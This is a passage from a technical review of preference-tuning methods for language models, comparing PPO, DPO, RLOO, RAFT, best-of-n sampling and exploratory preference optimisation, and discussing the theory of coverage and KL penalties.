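| Anthropic's comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

The SFT model averaged 56.8. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Replacing StackExchange with UltraFeedback added 4.3 points under DPO and 4.9 under PPO. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets. The best DPO runs improved instruction-following by more than 8 points and truthfulness by more than 12, so the overall average understates how much good preference data can change some behaviours.

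A developer already using UltraFeedback cannot make that gain again. The researchers also identified the better datasets using the same benchmarks they used to compare the algorithms, so some of the best data's advantage may come from selection.

PPO led by 0.7 points on average, but the results varied by skill and dataset. It led by 2.3 points on safety, entirely because of Chatbot Arena, where training on users' votes reduced safety under both methods, but by less under PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO led on safety by an average of 0.2 points. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding, partly because DPO made the model worse at it. DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness.

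Ivison and colleagues then varied the reward model. Enlarging the model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with UltraFeedback as the data, increased the gain from best-of-16 sampling on the long-answer benchmarks from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but raised the average after PPO on the full set only from 62.2 to 62.8. A comparison of PPO with best-of-n selection can therefore depend on the reward model. The larger reward model helped more when PPO trained on prompts similar to the test questions, raising the score on school mathematics problems from 46% after SFT to 62%. PPO can use such prompts without the labelled preference pairs that ordinary DPO needs.

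PPO's lead over DPO was also smaller than the damage from one bad combination. In a further experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, and PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts to the last of these runs lowered the average to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the SFT model. (The paper's discussion says that DPO beat PPO in the Llama 3 runs, but its own table has PPO ahead.)

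Later work at the same institute did not reproduce PPO's small lead. In the Tülu 3 experiments, PPO with an untuned reward model scored slightly below length-normalised DPO. A difference of around one point seems to depend as much on the implementation and settings as on the choice between PPO and DPO.

### Why people draw different lessons from the two papers

Researchers tend to cite Xu and colleagues for the claim that well-tuned PPO beats DPO, and Ivison and colleagues for the claim that data matters more than the algorithm. Both groups found that PPO outperformed DPO, but Ivison and colleagues also compared the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the data.

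Xu and colleagues included code problems with reliable tests, where PPO had a large advantage, and datasets that did not match the starting model, which hurt DPO. Ivison and colleagues used a stronger general-purpose SFT model and averaged over many benchmarks, some of which hardly respond to preference tuning. For example, none of the DPO runs on Tülu 2 13B changed the factual knowledge score by as much as a point. Averaging over such benchmarks makes the effect of changing the optimiser look small, but it also shrinks the apparent effect of changing the dataset, so it does not explain why the data had the larger effect.

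The safety experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* supports both lessons. Removing pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8%, with no change to the optimiser. The filtered data closed most of the gap with PPO on safety, which the researchers had put first, but it also made the answers less helpful.

Ivison and colleagues' figures are more relevant for a developer with ordinary preference data and a suitable SFT model. For that developer, better preference data probably helps more than switching from DPO to PPO. The choice of optimiser can matter much more when there is a reliable automatic reward or a large mismatch between the model and the preference pairs.

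### Simpler reinforcement learning

*Back to Basics* removed parts of PPO one at a time to test whether language models need them. With a Llama 7B model and Anthropic's comparisons, the reward rose steadily as λ went from 0 to 1, which makes PPO rely less on the value model's intermediate predictions. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward.

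The researchers then compared whole methods, with GPT-4 as judge. In this comparison, RAFT samples from the current policy and runs SFT on the best response, so it is another direct test of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Pythia 6.9B generated the summaries. Win rates are measured against human-written summaries or the preferred answers in Anthropic's data.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
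|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat RAFT in every comparison that used the same reward model and number of samples. Its average lead was 5.3 points with two responses per prompt and 2.4 with four. RAFT benefits more from extra samples because it trains on only one response per prompt. Meta drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt for Llama 3, and these figures don't show whether RLOO would still lead at that number.

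RAFT was also more sensitive to noise in the reward. Adding random noise to the scores reduced its training reward much more than RLOO's. This is probably because noise that puts a poor response in first place changes RAFT's only training example for that prompt, whereas RLOO still learns from the other responses.

The PPO results need more caution because, in the Llama dialogue runs, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. Its 32% win rate with such short answers looks more like a failed run than a limit of PPO. The three-point gap between PPO and REINFORCE on summaries is probably a better measure of how much PPO's extra components hurt performance. RLOO's larger lead over PPO also includes the benefit of drawing two or four responses per prompt.

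Two of the groups that reported good results with PPO, Dubois and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, had set λ to 1. At that setting, PPO's value model serves only as a baseline, which makes the method close to REINFORCE. The disagreement is therefore partly about which version of PPO to test.

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) thought that *Back to Basics* had tried too few settings. They gave 17 algorithms the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations per method and task. The study's more than 3,500 training runs all used 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data.

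REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO, DPO, IPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning all finished near the top, but PPO did not. This supports the case for simpler reinforcement learning but not the clear ranking in *Back to Basics*, because rejection-sampling fine-tuning matched the best methods with only two or four samples per prompt. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collected new pairs during training, so the DPO result does not show that a fixed dataset is enough.

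A grid over three settings for each method leaves more of PPO untuned, because PPO has more settings than most of its rivals. A developer with a small budget may still find the comparison fair, since being hard to tune is one of PPO's drawbacks. For most methods, the best learning rate was the lowest one reported, which suggests that an even lower rate might have changed the results.

The order within the leading group is uncertain, partly because the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model whose accuracy the researchers put at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a method that really wins 60% of contests would appear to win 54%. Each evaluation also used only 200 prompts, giving a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could hide or reverse a difference of that size.

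### Selecting correct solutions in mathematics

The most favourable recent result for rejection sampling comes from mathematics. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with GRPO and PPO on reasoning problems. RAFT trained only on responses with a positive reward and performed competitively with both.

Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's benefit to the fact that it ignores prompts whose responses are all wrong. Dropping those prompts helped more than dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They therefore propose a simpler method, Reinforce-Rej, which removes prompts with only wrong or only correct responses and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update to the rest. They report that it is more stable and achieves its gains with less KL divergence.

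These findings apply only partly to learning from preferences, because a verifiable reward avoids two problems that arise when a learned reward is used to select responses. A solution that passes the check is usually worth imitating, and the check can reject every response to a prompt. A reward model always ranks one response first, even if all of them are poor. It has no natural score below which a response counts as wrong, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix a zero point.

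The highest-scoring response may be the one that best exploits the reward model. *Back to Basics* found that RAFT is sensitive to reward noise, so it may do worse with a model of human preferences, which is much noisier than an answer checker. Graded scores also make it harder to find prompts the policy can't learn from, because equally good answers rarely get identical scores.

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments on preferences, GRPO did much worse than DPO at summarising Reddit posts. The models had trained on this domain, so the researchers may not have run GRPO for long enough or with the right settings. The result is therefore weak evidence against GRPO.

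## What theory says about coverage, sampling and optimiser choice

Training on fresh samples often works better than training on fixed pairs, although the derivation of DPO suggests that PPO and DPO should end at the same policy. Several groups have since proved which conditions must hold for the two to reach the same policy, and what can happen when one of them fails.

### When PPO and DPO agree

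PPO and DPO both reach the policy that people's judgements favour if four conditions hold. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that there is a true reward to recover. The data must include enough comparisons to estimate that reward. Training must reach the exact optimum, with a model flexible enough to represent it. And the comparisons must cover the responses that either final policy might produce.

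Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. Song, Swamy and colleagues point out in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that the usual claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF holds only if DPO's implicit reward is accurate for every possible response. Supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average, for responses like those in the training data.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPO-style training and DPO have the same solutions when trained on the same preference pairs, however few the pairs and however poor their coverage. The proof assumes exact optimisation, a policy class that contains the solutions, and a reward model that can express exactly the same rewards as the policy. Under these assumptions, the two methods can agree and still be wrong, because both fit the same Bradley–Terry likelihood and make the same mistake if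 that model describes people's preferences badly.

Under these assumptions, sampling new responses for a reward model to label should not help when the reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO. Tang and colleagues found that it did help, so at least one assumption must fail in practice.

### A response that no pair contains

Suppose a model can give three responses, A, B and C, and every comparison pairs A with B. People choose A 73% of the time, a score difference of 1. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each and C 0.02, and β is 1. The DPO loss is lowest when A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C. Both of these policies satisfy that:

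| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.716 | 0.264 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 3.21 |

The pairs don't favour the first policy, even if C is a terrible response. Sampling from the second policy exposes the problem, because nine in ten responses are C and a person or a reward model can judge them. Even without a judgement, the KL penalty deducts log(0.90/0.02), about 3.8, each time C is sampled. DPO never makes that deduction because it compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset.

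A reward model trained on the same pairs has no data on C either and may score it wrongly, but the size of the score limits the effect of the error. If A scores 1, B scores 0 and C mistakenly scores 3, the optimal policy gives C a probability of about 18%. For that probability to reach 90%, the reward model would have to score C at about 6.7. Reinforcement learning is therefore protected from such errors only if the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them.

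Xu and colleagues describe a more extreme case, where the reference model never writes the third response. DPO can minimise its loss by giving the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. PPO gives all the probability to the first response, because any probability on the third makes the KL penalty infinite. Song and colleagues object that such examples rely on labels that never vary, which would need an infinite difference in reward. Their own version uses noisy labels and an implicit reward that is almost exact. If the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 too low and β is 1, the probabilities of A and B add up to e^(−0.1), or 0.905, leaving 0.095 for C. If β is 0.1, the same error leaves 0.63 for C.

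These examples show what the loss permits. DPO starts from the reference model, and nothing in the loss specifically pushes the model towards C. But C can gain probability when A and B both become less likely, as often happens to the two responses in a DPO pair.

Where the lost probability goes depends on how the model generalises. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses that shared 16 features, and included only the first 50 in the comparisons. DPO and reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely, although it appeared in no pair, and made the preferred responses in the data less likely. When they simulated 500 responses with no shared features and put half of them in the data, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of quality. A language model's parameters do link similar texts, so comparisons of A and B provide information about C if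 C resembles them.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

The theory measures coverage by the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant, C_global, for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires a limit, C_local, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

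Song and colleagues assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the pairs come from the reference model. They also assume that the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses. The amount by which each policy falls short of the best is then at most a constant times

DPO: C_global · √ε

reinforcement learning: C_local · √ε.

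The second result also requires the learned reward to be bounded by R′, which keeps the trained policy within a KL divergence of 2R′/β. C_local is never larger than C_global. The researchers also prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage.

A language model gives every text some probability, so global coverage holds, but its constant, C_global, is enormous. If each token in a 50-token response has probability 0.1, the response has probability 10^−50, so C_global is at least 10^50. The local guarantee can be weak too. With rewards bounded by 1 and β at 0.05, it allows a divergence of 40 nats, more than twice that of Stiennon and colleagues' final policies. The theorems therefore show which method has the better worst case, but they don't predict the size of the gap in a real run.

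Poor coverage could explain why DPO did better in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment after extra SFT on responses from the preference data, since that SFT brought the reference model closer to the pairs. Song and colleagues tested the idea more directly with HyPO, which trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss but also samples from the current policy to compute a KL penalty. Nobody labels the samples, so any improvement over DPO has to come from controlling drift from the reference model.

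On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO, compared with 44.4% with DPO. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence, at 49 nats compared with 69. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. These are averages over three runs. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so drift accounts for only part of PPO's advantage. The researchers suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

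### Best-of-n and a reward model's rare mistakes

Best-of-n sampling can make any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. With 64 samples, a probability of 0.1% can therefore rise to at most 6.4%.

The KL formula for best-of-n follows from the same fact. Let u be the share of responses that score lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection changes that response's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64.

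The formula is exact if no single response has a noticeable probability and no two scores tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely answers to a question, best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, so the divergence is only about 0.69 nats.

Drawing more samples has diminishing returns because each extra sample is less likely to add anything. If 5% of a model's responses are good, the chance of drawing at least one good response is 56% with 16 samples and 96% with 64. Increasing the number to 256 can add less than four percentage points.

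When the reward model is imperfect, drawing more samples can make the selected response worse. Suppose 5% of responses are good, 0.1% are worthless but score slightly higher than the good ones, and the reward model is otherwise right. Best-of-n then returns a good response 55% of the time with 16 samples, 90% with 64, 77% with 256 and 37% with 1,000. The error hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy, but a large set of samples is likely to include one of the worthless responses, which best-of-n then selects.

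Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version for a fixed prompt. Let R be the largest possible reward, ε² the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and C the average ratio between the target policy's probabilities and the reference model's, taken over the target policy's responses. Once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the target policy by at most a constant times

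R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √n · ε.

As the number of samples grows, the first term shrinks because a good response is easier to find, and the second term grows because the search reaches more of the reward model's mistakes. In the example above, ε² is 0.001, so with 1,000 samples the second term reaches 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that best-of-1024 failed to beat best-of-16 because human labels were inconsistent. The bound supports this explanation, since a larger ε lowers the best n. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

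They propose a method that does not always take the top score. It uses one set of samples to set a threshold, then goes through a second set and accepts each response with a probability that grows with how far its score exceeds the threshold. In the example, if the threshold excludes ordinary responses, this returns a worthless response only about 2% of the time, however many samples are available. The best threshold depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, so a developer still has to tune a setting that controls the threshold. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can copy the same mistakes into its training set, but the theorem covers only selection, not what a model learns from those mistakes.

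### A bonus for exploring

Online DPO explores passively, so it too depends on what the model already writes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how much passive exploration can miss.

Suppose there are two possible responses, and the better one scores 1 point higher but has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy would give the better response a probability of about 99.8%. Online DPO, drawing two responses per round, would need about 500,000 rounds on average to sample it once. Until then, every pair contains the same response twice and provides no training signal.

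Xie and colleagues prove that, for some reference model of this kind, online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds when β is 0.05 and 134,000 when β is 0.01. These figures do not carry over directly to real pipelines, because β is meaningful only relative to the reward scale.

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and a labeller compares them. The policy then trains on all the pairs so far, with one term added to the DPO loss:

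α · Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum covers the responses ỹ that the reference model wrote. Minimising this makes those responses less likely. At the start of training, such a response has a coefficient of 0.5β − α if it wins its comparison and −0.5β − α if it loses. The lost probability moves to other responses, which the policy can then try. If they prove worse, the labels push the policy back.

XPO's guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the best policy, bounded changes in log-probability, and an exact minimum in every round. To get within e of the best policy, XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/e² and to a coverage constant. The constant depends on the distribution that best covers the policy class, so a poor reference model does not raise it. In the two-response example it is at most 2, while the reference model's coverage constant is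 a million.

The number of comparisons required also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so widening the range from 1 to 3 multiplies it by about 3,000 or more. Xie and colleagues say all such guarantees for the Bradley–Terry model share this problem. The exact minimum is also difficult to reach, and they expect this to be hardest when β is small, which is when passive exploration fails.

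In a small test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. The researchers warn that changing the random seed can move these win rates by three or four points, so the test does not establish that XPO is better.

The argument about passive exploration has more support elsewhere. It could explain why Phi-2 did better with UltraFeedback's responses than with its own in Sun and colleagues' experiments. It also suggests that developers can use other models' responses or annotators' edits to put good text directly into the comparisons, which is simpler than adding an exploration bonus.

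### When judging is easier than writing

Labels from a reward model help even when that model was trained only on the same preference pairs as DPO, and poor coverage does not fully explain why.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. A reward model may therefore learn a good rule for judging responses from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to produce them. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches among all policies.

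This two-stage procedure provably gives the same answer as directly fitting the pairs with the search restricted in that way. The proof assumes that the policy can represent the optimum exactly. It doesn't cover the claim that training finds simple rules with less data, which is a hypothesis about neural networks.

The experiments used Pythia models tuned on Reddit summaries, with DPO as the optimiser throughout. In the online condition, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original pairs selected the best and worst for a new round of DPO. The win rate, with GPT-4o as judge, was about 10 to 12 points higher than for offline DPO, even with fewer human comparisons.

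They then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier. Ordinary reward models were better than DPO's implicit reward at predicting held-out labels and at choosing among new samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked responses about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

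The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will vanish when judging is no easier than writing. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one point. In a second test, the reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, so a good judge would need to know that summary and could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement in this test.

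Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries better because far fewer are possible, so the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the overlap test, the reward model never saw the human-written summary and may just have been inaccurate. The argument does fit Zhang, Zhou and Cai's finding that a separate preference model improved offline DPO without any new responses.

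### How real training departs from the assumptions

Most of these results assume that one true reward explains all the labels. Suppose three labellers rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three responses the same score, so neither the PPO nor the DPO objective favours moving away from the reference model, even though every labeller has a clear ranking. Swamy and colleagues call the single-reward assumption unreasonable for labels pooled from many people, and suggest models that compare pairs directly.

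The theorems also assume that the objective is solved exactly. Under that assumption, PPO, RLOO and GRPO are equivalent if they maximise the same objective, so the theorems give no basis for choosing between them. Real runs stop early, often after a single pass over the data for DPO or a few hundred iterations for PPO. This limits how far the policy moves, which may prevent some of the worst cases that DPO's loss permits.

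The pairs also often come from a different source than the theory assumes. Song and colleagues' guarantees assume that the reference model wrote both responses, while Olmo 3's DPO pairs came from two other models. Geng and colleagues showed that such pairs can still work well, probably because the model generalises from them in ways that a coverage constant does not measure.

A developer cannot compute these constants, because the coverage ratio runs over every possible text and the reward model's error is measured against a true reward that nobody observes. The developer can still use the policy's own samples to estimate its KL divergence and have people label some of its latest responses, which would catch a case like C in the three-response example.
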